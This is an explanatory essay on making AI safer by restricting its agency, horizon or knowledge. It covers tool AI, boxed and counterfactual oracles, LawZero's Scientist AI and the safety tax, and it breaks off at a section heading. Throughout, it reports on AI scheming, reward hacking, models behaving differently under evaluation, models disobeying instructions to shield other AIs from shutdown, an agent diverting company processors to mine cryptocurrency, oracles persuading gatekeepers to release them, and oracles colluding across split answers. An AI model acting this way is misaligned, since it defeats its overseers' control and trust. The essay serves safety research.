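# Making AI safe by limiting its agency or its knowledge of the world, and what that costs in automated labor

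## What it means to limit an AI's agency or its knowledge of the world

Limiting an AI's agency means building the system without something it would need to pursue its own ends. Designers can leave out goals, the ability to act or to plan far ahead, knowledge of the world and of the system itself, or competence outside one domain. The aim is for the system to stay safe even if its training went wrong in ways nobody noticed. But the missing part is usually also useful, and an AI that cannot act alone cannot fully take over a person's work.

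An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. A program that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and releases the fix is an agent. A *tool AI* gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a person. An *oracle* is a tool AI that only answers questions, and writers usually imagine it as very capable and isolated from the outside world. The proposals here go against the industry trend, since the leading AI companies are putting more and more effort into agents.

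### What a takeover would require

These designs are meant to prevent loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. To escape control against its developers' wishes, a system would need a goal that conflicts with theirs. Almost any goal could give it a reason to resist control, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. The system would also need to plan far enough ahead to behave well now for a later benefit. It would need to understand the world and its own situation, including that it is an AI, how its developers train and test it, and who runs it. Researchers call this self-knowledge *situational awareness*. It would also need a way to act, through computers or people. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith,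 lists similar conditions for "scheming", which means performing well in training as a route to power later. Each proposal for a limited AI removes one of these conditions.

An AI can acquire a bad goal without anyone intending it. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, then improve it with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The score only approximates what the designers want, so a model can score well by doing something they did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, illustrates the problem with an apocryphal nail factory. The factory made masses of tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number, and huge, equally useless ones when it was set by weight.

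LawZero, Bengio's research organization, argues in *Goals Without Authors* that a model picks up goal-directed behavior in the first stage of training, by imitating people who have goals, and that reinforcement learning, the second stage, strengthens it. LawZero calls the result implicit agency. As an example from outside a laboratory, it cites a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. Explicit agency comes from engineers who put a model in a loop and tell it to continue until the task is done. The code for such a loop, which calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools, is called a *scaffold*. In *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, the scaffold includes the fixed prompt, the code that routes the model's requests to tools and the code that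 extracts its answers.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. They rated situational awareness lowest, at "weakly implausible", because the study with the soundest method found evidence against it and the two studies that found evidence for it could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. However, the review only covers models up to mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. That finding matters most for limiting knowledge, because a model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test makes the results unreliable, even if its self-knowledge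 is shallow.

The most direct evidence for restricting goals comes from *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for scheming. Adding an explicit long-term goal sharply raised scheming rates, to between 74% and 81% in all four models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some scheming also appeared with no stated goal, no pressure and no instruction to scheme, so leaving goals out of the prompt does not fully prevent it. None of this scheming amounts to a takeover, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put current capabilities below the level needed for loss of control, while noting growing evidence of the component skills.

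### Five restrictions

| Restriction | Plain example | Risk it should lower | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| On action | A program recommends trades and a person places them | Harm that happens before anyone can step in | Bad or manipulative advice that the person follows |
| On goals | A predictor estimates the chance that a drug will work and gains nothing from the outcome | Plans to gain power or avoid shutdown | Someone adds a scaffold and turns the predictor into an agent |
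| On horizon | A coding assistant earns its score on the next edit alone | Good behavior now as a way to power later | Cheating within the edit itself |
| On knowledge | A general model learns from text with everything about AI taken out | Good behavior only when a test is under way | The model infers the missing facts from the rest |
| On domain | A Go program plays Go and can do nothing else | Hacking, deception and other skills from outside the domain | Accidents and misuse inside the domain |

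Three of these have names that recur in the literature. A *non-agentic predictor* is trained to estimate how likely statements are and is not rewarded for the effects of its answers. *Myopia* means optimizing only for the reward of the current step or episode, where an episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. *Narrow AI* is competent in one domain and little else.

An AI's actions can be restricted in more ways than the table shows. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a system's access, the channels through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, what it may do through those channels. For example, a company can let a model read its accounts without letting it make payments. The risk also depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, so the same permission is riskier in a power grid's control room than in a customer service chat.

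Nearly all of these limits leave human misuse possible. Bengio and colleagues concede that a person could use a system with no goals at all to design a bioweapon or tailor propaganda for an election. The person could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results, which would make the system the core of an agent. They propose a *guardrail*, a check that blocks any output or action judged too likely to cause harm, along with laws and treaties. Restricting a model's goals or horizon does almost nothing to prevent misuse, but restricting its knowledge or domain helps directly, since a model cannot pass on a recipe it never learned.

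People can also lose control more slowly, by relying on AI for so many important decisions that their oversight is no longer meaningful. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control. Using an oracle doesn't prevent it, because if a government follows the oracle's advice every time, an official's signature on each order is only a formality.

### The restrictions are independent

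An AI system can have broad knowledge but little ability to act, or it can act freely within a narrow domain. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without supervision), efficacy (causal effect on the surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy but only 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 3 for generality but only 2 for autonomy, because a person has to start each task and check the output, and 2 for efficacy, because it affects the world only through the people who read its output. AlphaGo, the Go program, gets 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves, but it can act only on a Go board.

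The chatbot's efficacy in this scheme is above zero. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve zero for systems that only observe, and influence through a human reader counts as influence, so restricting action never completely removes a system's effect on the world. They also stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and scaffold. A restriction on action is therefore mostly outside the model, and whoever runs the model can lift it in an afternoon. A gap in knowledge is in the model itself, so filling it requires further training or at least supplying the missing information.

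Their four scales do not include knowledge of oneself. LawZero gives the most developed account of self-knowledge, and of why removing a single ingredient might be enough.

### LawZero's three pillars of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three.

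Goal-directedness is the most important part of the definition, which sets a low bar for it. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that artificially gives a particular class double weight also qualifies, while one that learns only to fit its observations does not. Under this definition, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals as a predictor, but it can easily acquire them from reinforcement learning or a scaffold.

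A system with great intelligence and strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with great intelligence and vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues conclude that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that it "substantially reduces the associated risks". The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a pillar that comes in degrees is hard to remove completely. Bengio and colleagues note that even a model sealed in an isolated computer has some affordances if it can talk to its operators. LawZero therefore plans to limit both affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence as much as possible. The result would be Scientist AI, a very knowledgeable non-agentic predictor.

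The five restrictions fit the three pillars fairly well. Limits on action reduce affordances, limits on goals and horizon reduce goal-directedness, and limits on knowledge and domain reduce intelligence. Bengio and colleagues treat situational awareness as the product of all three pillars, because a system has to observe its surroundings, keep track of its aims over time and reason about both. They also think narrow agents, such as a self-driving system, may be safe to operate if their capabilities are limited enough, but they warn that several narrow systems might collude.

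### Karnofsky's limited AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for tool AI as early as 2012. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) covers more kinds of limits. It considers what a company close to building very powerful AI could do if it had about a year. One option is to train deliberately limited systems: some without situational awareness, some myopic, and some rewarded for plans that look good to human reviewers, regardless of how the plans turn out. A system of the last kind would gain nothing by tampering with results in the world, though it might still learn to write plans that merely look good.

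*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, presents limited AI as one of three hopes, along with reading the internal workings of models and using AI systems to check one another. Karnofsky compares asking a system to write whatever code a particular person would write with asking it for whatever code achieves a goal, including solutions no person would think of. The first approach leaves much less room for unpredictable behavior, but he guesses that the second gets more done in a competitive world.

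The hope is that limited systems might be good enough to do large amounts of safety research, and that this research might make unlimited systems safe. The weak point, according to Karnofsky, is that systems able to do that research could probably also speed up the building of more powerful AI, so developers would have to choose safety over speed until the research was finished. Teams of limited systems could do more by dividing up hard problems, but a team might be more dangerous than any of its members.

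### The safety tax

Whether anyone builds a safer AI depends on how much performance, money or time they must give up to do so. This loss is called the *safety tax*, or alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one, to the maximum tax, where making the system safe makes it useless. The entry credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the two basic responses: finding the will to accept the tax and reducing it.

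For limited AI the tax takes three forms, and they behave differently.

One form of alignment tax is lower capability, where the restricted system does the same job less well. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed measuring this by the extra computation the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computation, so the tax is 100%. Cheaper computing makes this tax easier to bear.

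A tool AI needs a person to review and carry out what it proposes. If a task takes 300 steps and each approval takes a minute, someone spends five hours approving them. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce that time, and a faster model only makes the proposals queue up sooner.

Some tasks cannot be automated at all if a human must approve each action. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, cannot approve a swerve in time to miss a child in the road. The restriction removes the whole value of automation for that task, though the loss is small in scale.

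AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* judges safety proposals by how soon they could be ready, as well as by performance and cost. The timing criterion is hard to meet for any design that still exists mainly on paper.

The tolerable tax depends on the use. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a product whose customers can easily switch to a rival. Safety research done by AI has no such customers. If the computing for that research would otherwise cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. Leike thought a tax of that size, or perhaps one ten times higher, could be acceptable.

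## Tool AI and oracles that answer but do not act

Two approaches to restricting an AI's actions developed around 2012. A tool AI would work like ordinary software, only calculating and displaying results, even if it were very capable. Researchers studying oracles assumed a superintelligence with its own goals and asked how people could confine it and still get useful answers.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

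In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to design an AI with reliably "friendly" goals. Karnofsky (2012) argued against it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, partly because he thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program gains nothing by tricking the driver.

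In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can make the software display the action instead of executing it. Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all modern software. For example, Watson, which played the quiz show Jeopardy, could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores.

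He did not want people to confuse this with an oracle. Writers on oracles usually imagined a system with a goal, which people either confined or somehow designed to be helpful. A tool in his sense has no goal, so it doesn't need to be confined. It can misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no reason to deceive. Later writing, such as *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, uses "oracle" in a broader sense that includes tools.

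Karnofsky also answered three objections he had often heard. The first was that a self-improving AI must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous to collect data. He replied that it could propose what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that such a person would also ignore theories of friendly goals, so the remedy was security against reckless launches.

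The answer about data is less reassuring than it looks. People drop review steps because the system has been working well, and each step they drop moves it a little closer to being an agent.

### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, thought the word "display" hid most of the proposal's difficulty. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012) lists four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to find a good plan without checking every possible plan, and one to explain the result. Explanation is a problem even in chess. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a supposedly cancer-curing protein, the user cannot tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will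 fold as promised. A laboratory could test the protein on cells first, but there is no such test for a plan that reshapes an economy.

Trying to fix this by rewarding good explanations can make things worse. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It replies that the patient will soon die and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

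Whether a tool would do this depends on what it scores. Google Maps scores a route by what would happen if someone drove it. The program in the disease example scores a message by what happens after someone reads it, so a message that manipulates the reader can score well. Commenters on *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, defended tool AI by arguing that a tool reports which plans score highest and does not choose what to report based on the effects of reporting it.

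Yudkowsky doubted that the two could stay separate. A program that explains things well has to predict what its reader will understand and decide which effects to mention. For example, two plans might both rescue a grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Listing every effect of each plan would take too long, and a short list is useful only if the program can identify the music as important to her.

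Armstrong thought summarizing the plan was nearly the whole problem. The best plan for a large goal would probably be a string of instructions such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, and a person reading them would have no idea what they would lead to. People also cannot train the program by picking the better of two summaries unless they already understand the plans. They could do this with toy problems, but success there does not guarantee good summaries of plans that affect everyone.

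Having people carry out a tool's plans rules out some bad ones. Armstrong imagined a plan to kill named people one after another. An agent could start killing, but people would stop after the first couple of murders, so a tool that accounted for their reactions would not rank the plan highly. But such a tool would favor plans that nobody stops, including plans whose harm appears only when it is too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent. Commenters objected that he had assumed an opaque superintelligence, while Karnofsky seemed to have in mind a weaker system whose reasoning people could inspect.

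Karnofsky answered with a procedure in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. The program computes a plan and prints it through a fixed display routine that has no goal. People query the program about the plan's effects and adjust it until the plan looks safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They automate more only after many successes. He thought this was safer than trying to prove a design safe before running it. He compared the program to Google Maps, whose calculations no driver could follow but whose map is easy to understand. Yudkowsky countered that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to work out why it recommended a film.

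Both men were partly right about the systems companies now build. A developer can turn an agent built on a language model into a tool by leaving out the part of the scaffold that carries out the model's proposals. But the model contains no readable list of options and scores, and any explanation it gives of a plan is just more output from the same network.

### Keeping an oracle confined

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways to control a superintelligent oracle. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes confining the oracle to a sealed computer with no moving parts under its control, a text channel and perhaps explosives in case something goes wrong. Armstrong considered these physical precautions well understood and saw a greater danger in the oracle persuading people to let it out.

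The evidence for this was five informal role-plays in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and another person played the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded three of the five gatekeepers to let him out. Five games with a small prize are weak evidence about a guarded laboratory, but an AI more capable than a human might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky was by text.

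Armstrong still thought a safe oracle was much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. People with opposed politics or religions would want an autonomous AI to do very different things, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Operators could reset the oracle after every question, which would make long plans harder. They could check a random sample of its answers, choosing the sample only after it had answered. They could put the same question to several differently built oracles that had no contact with one another, so that a lie would succeed only if all the oracles told the same one.

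Those last two checks catch false answers. They do not catch a self-fulfilling prediction, because it comes true.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the reward for influencing people. They assumed the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible message would get it released, and it values release above everything else. Their main design works like this:

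1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives its answer before it can know whether anyone will read it.
3. With a small probability, say 1%, the system erases the answer unread. An automatic scorer waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. In the other 99% of cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

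The reward is therefore *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* measures accuracy. *S* must be a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives an honest estimate the best expected score when the estimate cannot affect the outcome. A common one penalizes the squared error.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody hears a forecast. A published forecast of 5% changes nothing, but a forecast of 99% starts a run on the bank that makes failure 99% likely. Both forecasts are then accurate. Counting failure as 1 and survival as 0, the average squared errors are:

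| Forecast | Scored after people read it | Scored only when erased |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.931 |

An ordinary oracle scores almost five times better with a forecast that starts the bank run, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A counterfactual oracle is scored only when its forecast is erased before anyone reads it. The bank then still has a 5% chance of failing, so the same forecast scores about twenty times worse than the honest one. The 1% chance of erasure scales both penalties equally, so it does not change which forecast is better. Persuading a reader to release the oracle also earns nothing, since the reward is already fixed at zero when the reader sees the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces causes and effects to reach the same conclusion, that the oracle has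 no incentive to influence the actual world because what happens there does not affect its reward.

The argument assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with its scorer and maximizes this reward. If training has given the oracle a different goal, it may accept a bad score to manipulate the people who read its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scoring on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6, with a published forecast of 6, earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment shows that a network can learn from erased cases alone, but that the forecasts people read are then wrong because reading them changes the profits. It doesn't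 test safety, since such a simple network couldn't have manipulated anyone.

The design suits forecasts that a machine can check soon, and it fits many other requests badly:

- **Advice that someone has to act on.** An oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors actually try the treatment in the erased cases.
- **Distant outcomes.** The scorer cannot reward a forecast about 2056 until 2056.
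- **Training that needs a lot of feedback.** With a 1% erasure rate, 1,000 scored answers take about 100,000 questions.
- **Questions that people cannot leave unanswered.** After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Counterfactual oracles are useful for giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want forecasts of danger to be self-negating, and a counterfactual oracle reports what will go wrong if nobody reads its warning. With real erasures, though, 1% of those warnings would never reach anyone. The paper's design avoids this by erasing answers only in the world model that the system uses to choose its answer. The answer then depends on how well this model describes a situation that never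 occurs.

### Forecasts that take their readers into account

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes what would happen if nobody read it, a condition that anyone reading it knows is false. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so they often need a forecast that includes their own reaction.

An oracle could instead look for a forecast that remains true after publication. For the company above, that means solving *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives 10.5. But rewarding an oracle for accuracy does not reliably produce such forecasts. Suppose publishing a probability *p* makes an event's actual probability 0.3 + 0.2*p*. The self-consistent forecast is 0.375. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.333, although the event would then happen with probability 0.367. The lower forecast scores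 slightly better because it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the forecast's small error. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, and performatively optimal if it gets the best expected score.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% would prove accurate because it discourages everyone, and so would 90%, because it attracts money and effort. A forecast of 80% also works, though precariously. By choosing which number to report, the oracle helps decide the startup's future, which the founder never asked it to do.

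Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report the smallest set of values that contains whatever would happen if the reader adopted any part of the set as the answer. In simple cases this is a range from the forecast that would be correct if nobody read it to the number that repeated publication and correction would approach. For the company, the corrections go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and approach 10.5, so the range would be 6 to 10.5 if people react to a range roughly as they would to some number inside it. This fixed rule removes the oracle's choice, but it gives the user a vaguer answer. It also requires honest estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives.

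*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts predictors in zero-sum competition. If each predictor's reward is its own score minus its rival's, making the world easier to predict raises both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged. In training its Scientist AI, LawZero tries to remove the incentive to make the world more predictable by never letting the effects of an answer influence what the predictor learns.

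### The low-bandwidth oracle

The second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose each one from a list that people wrote and checked beforehand. A choice among *N* options conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most 1 bit and a choice among 32 companies at most 5. The oracle cannot persuade people to release it if no option on the list would lead them to do so.

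The oracle's reward depends on what happens after it answers. An oracle choosing among 32 shares might receive 1 if its pick does best over the following week, 0 if it does worst and a value in between for other ranks. This also works for questions with no obvious right answer. To find a promising research project, a funder could fund both the oracle's pick and a project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out.

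The limit applies to each answer, so it fails if an oracle can spread a dangerous message over several answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can spell out more than a million different messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its current answer, which is a form of myopia. Using several oracles brings the problem back. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they cannot check the first half on its own, they can reward the oracles only after combining the halves, and the two could cooperate on a dangerous message. The safe method is to check and reward the first answer before asking for the second.

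Even a one-word answer can have large effects. If an oracle is asked whether a bank will fail, answering "yes" could start a run on the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose the question is which share will rise most, and share A would rise 8% and share B 7% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a share adds half a percentage point, naming B brings it only to 7.5%, so A is still the right answer. If naming a share adds three points, naming B brings it to 10%, above A's 8%. Either answer could then get the full reward, so the oracle would be choosing which share rises most rather than predicting it.

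The design also leaves much of the work to people. An oracle limited to 5-bit answers can choose among 32 research proposals, but people have to write the proposals.

### Plans that put the AI to work as an agent

Both oracle designs avoid open-ended planning, but a tool in Karnofsky's sense is supposed to produce plans. Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, argued that producing plans could by itself undo the restriction. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This step might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead involve copying the AI's software into another system or getting people to keep asking for its advice and following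 it.

The argument requires only a search that includes plans using the AI and ranks them by how well they work. Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* summarizes a related claim by Bostrom, that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. A participant in that discussion replied that tools are more transparent, and was confident that running an ordinary constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of conditions, would not produce an agent.

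One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that if a person tells it to complete a finite task and stop, creating an agent that carries on would violate the instruction. The answer was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still be to build an agent. The commenter also noted that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps searches only through routes. A tool for running a company would have to consider hiring, contracts and software, and it would be much less useful if it could never suggest automating something.

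Armstrong acknowledged that the argument works in a toy example and that it was an open question how far it extends to real systems. A person also has to accept the plan and can refuse one that openly recommends giving the AI control, so the danger lies mainly in plans that are too complicated to understand and in plans that people like. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seems like a good idea. Neither oracle design prevents this, and it can happen without the tool suggesting it. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects competition to push people toward agents anyway.

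## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no goals

LawZero wants to train Scientist AI, a predictor, purely to explain data that already exists, so that nothing in training favors one future over another. Its reward would never depend on real outcomes, whereas the counterfactual oracle's does, but only in cases where nobody has read its answer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, Bengio compared Scientist AI to a climate model, whose forecasts stay the same even if they lead people to do something stupid.

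The 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explained why a predictor without goals should be safe, but acknowledged that agency might still arise in several subtle ways. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify conditions the training must meet and try to prove that training that meets them would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor.

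Bengio thinks that leaving out reinforcement learning is not enough, because models also pick up goals by imitating people. He cites experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. Reward hacking does not explain this well, since it is unclear what a model gains by protecting another system, but people tend to protect others like themselves. LawZero therefore changes both the text that the predictor learns from and how the predictor is scored in training.

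### Recording who said what

The first stage, which Bengio and colleagues call *epistemic contextualization*, rewrites the training text as statements that are certainly true. If someone posts that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that this person wrote this on a particular site and date, which is true even though the Earth is round. They call such a record a *communication act*. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be turned into a true statement about who said it. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems are written as facts, in the form "x is true". *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) presented an earlier version, a "truthification pipeline", which already treated claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

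The two forms let users ask two different questions, such as "Would a doctor say that this treatment works?" and "Does this treatment work?" The answers can differ, and an ordinary language model tends to answer something like the first question even when the user means the second.

Most of the factual records would come from mathematics and software, although people mostly want to ask about medicine, politics or one another. Bengio replies that the factual records are meant to teach the predictor a form of statement that it can then apply to other subjects. Training also gives it practice at this, because whenever the data contains someone claiming x, the system must consider "x is true" as a possible explanation and assign it a probability. Even if thousands of people say that the Earth is flat, a shared false belief fits the rest of the data better than a flat planet does.

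Whether this works outside science is an empirical question. When asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of these hidden statements might drift. For example, "x is true" could come to mean "experts say x", which is usually right and hard to tell apart from the truth. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the same question in both forms, paraphrasing and translating it, and looking for contradictions in the answers. A predictor that consistently reported expert opinion could still pass many of these tests.

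### The predictor and the Explainer

The predictor, *Q*, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Training pushes this number toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from combining a starting belief with all the evidence:

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is the dataset of *n* records and P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior should be broad and favor causal explanations with short descriptions.

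Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, because there are too many possible explanations. Instead, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of hidden causes that might matter for the question, and *Q* estimates how likely each one is. The system repeats this with several sets and averages the results. This process resembles the chain of reasoning that current models write before answering, except that each step is a statement with a probability, and training penalizes steps that are inconsistent with each other.

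Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the available computing power, and never on the effects those answers would have. A predictor that is honest in this sense can still give wrong answers.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a patient asks whether a herbal supplement lowers blood pressure. With invented numbers, the system would work like this:

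1. During training, the labeling stage records that the manufacturer's website stated in 2025 that the supplement lowers blood pressure. It also records the readings from a trial, in which blood pressure fell no further in people who took the supplement than in people who did not.
2. The Explainer proposes two hidden statements: that the supplement works, and that the manufacturer would advertise it whether or not it works.
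3. The predictor starts from a 20% chance that the supplement works. The manufacturer would certainly make the claim if it were true and would make it 90% of the time if it were false, so the claim raises the probability only to 22%. The trial result had a 10% chance if the supplement works and a 90% chance if it does not, which brings the probability down to 3%.
4. The scaffold asks the predictor how likely serious harm to the patient is if the system releases this answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. Both estimates are 0.1%, so the patient sees the 3%, along with the two hidden statements as an explanation.

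Now suppose the patient asks whether 20 of her prescribed tablets would be fatal. The predictor puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1% if the system stays silent and 2% if it answers. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

Δ = logit(0.02) − logit(0.001) ≈ 3.0

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. With α set at 0.5, it would withhold this one. People choose both the threshold and the harmful event, *H*, that the guardrail checks for.

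The scaffold also chooses between self-consistent forecasts, such as the 10% and 90% that would both prove accurate for the startup. The predictor only answers conditional questions, such as how likely success is if the system publishes 10%. In symbols, a self-consistent forecast *q* satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

where "do" marks something the system does, as opposed to something it observes. The scaffold follows a written rule, such as taking the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast qualifies, it can take one that comes close. The choice still influences the startup's future, but people can read the rule and change it.

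### Consequence invariance

The central requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning. Developers also may not use accuracy after release to choose among the versions of a network they saved during training, or test two versions on live users and keep the more popular one.

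The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. If people observe what an answer led to, they can add this to the next version's dataset like any other record. The next version may then learn that a forecast started a bank run, but training will not score it on whether its own forecasts start one.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. Take any relabeling of future events, σ, that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabeling,

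*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

The training objective must also give *Q* and its relabeled version the same score, and each training step must treat them alike. An objective that scored predictors higher when their answers made heads more likely would not meet the first requirement, because swapping the labels would change the scores.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor forecasts each step, and its forecast shifts the odds. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the counter to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push right at both 3 and −3, and if it pushes right at 3 it must push left equally hard at −3. It could still steer the counter to 0, because pushing toward 0 from both sides is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many suitable symmetries the real situation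 has, which the paper does not analyze. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the formal requirement is hard to verify from a system's behavior, and they have not worked out exactly how it relates to the informal rule.

### The safety bound

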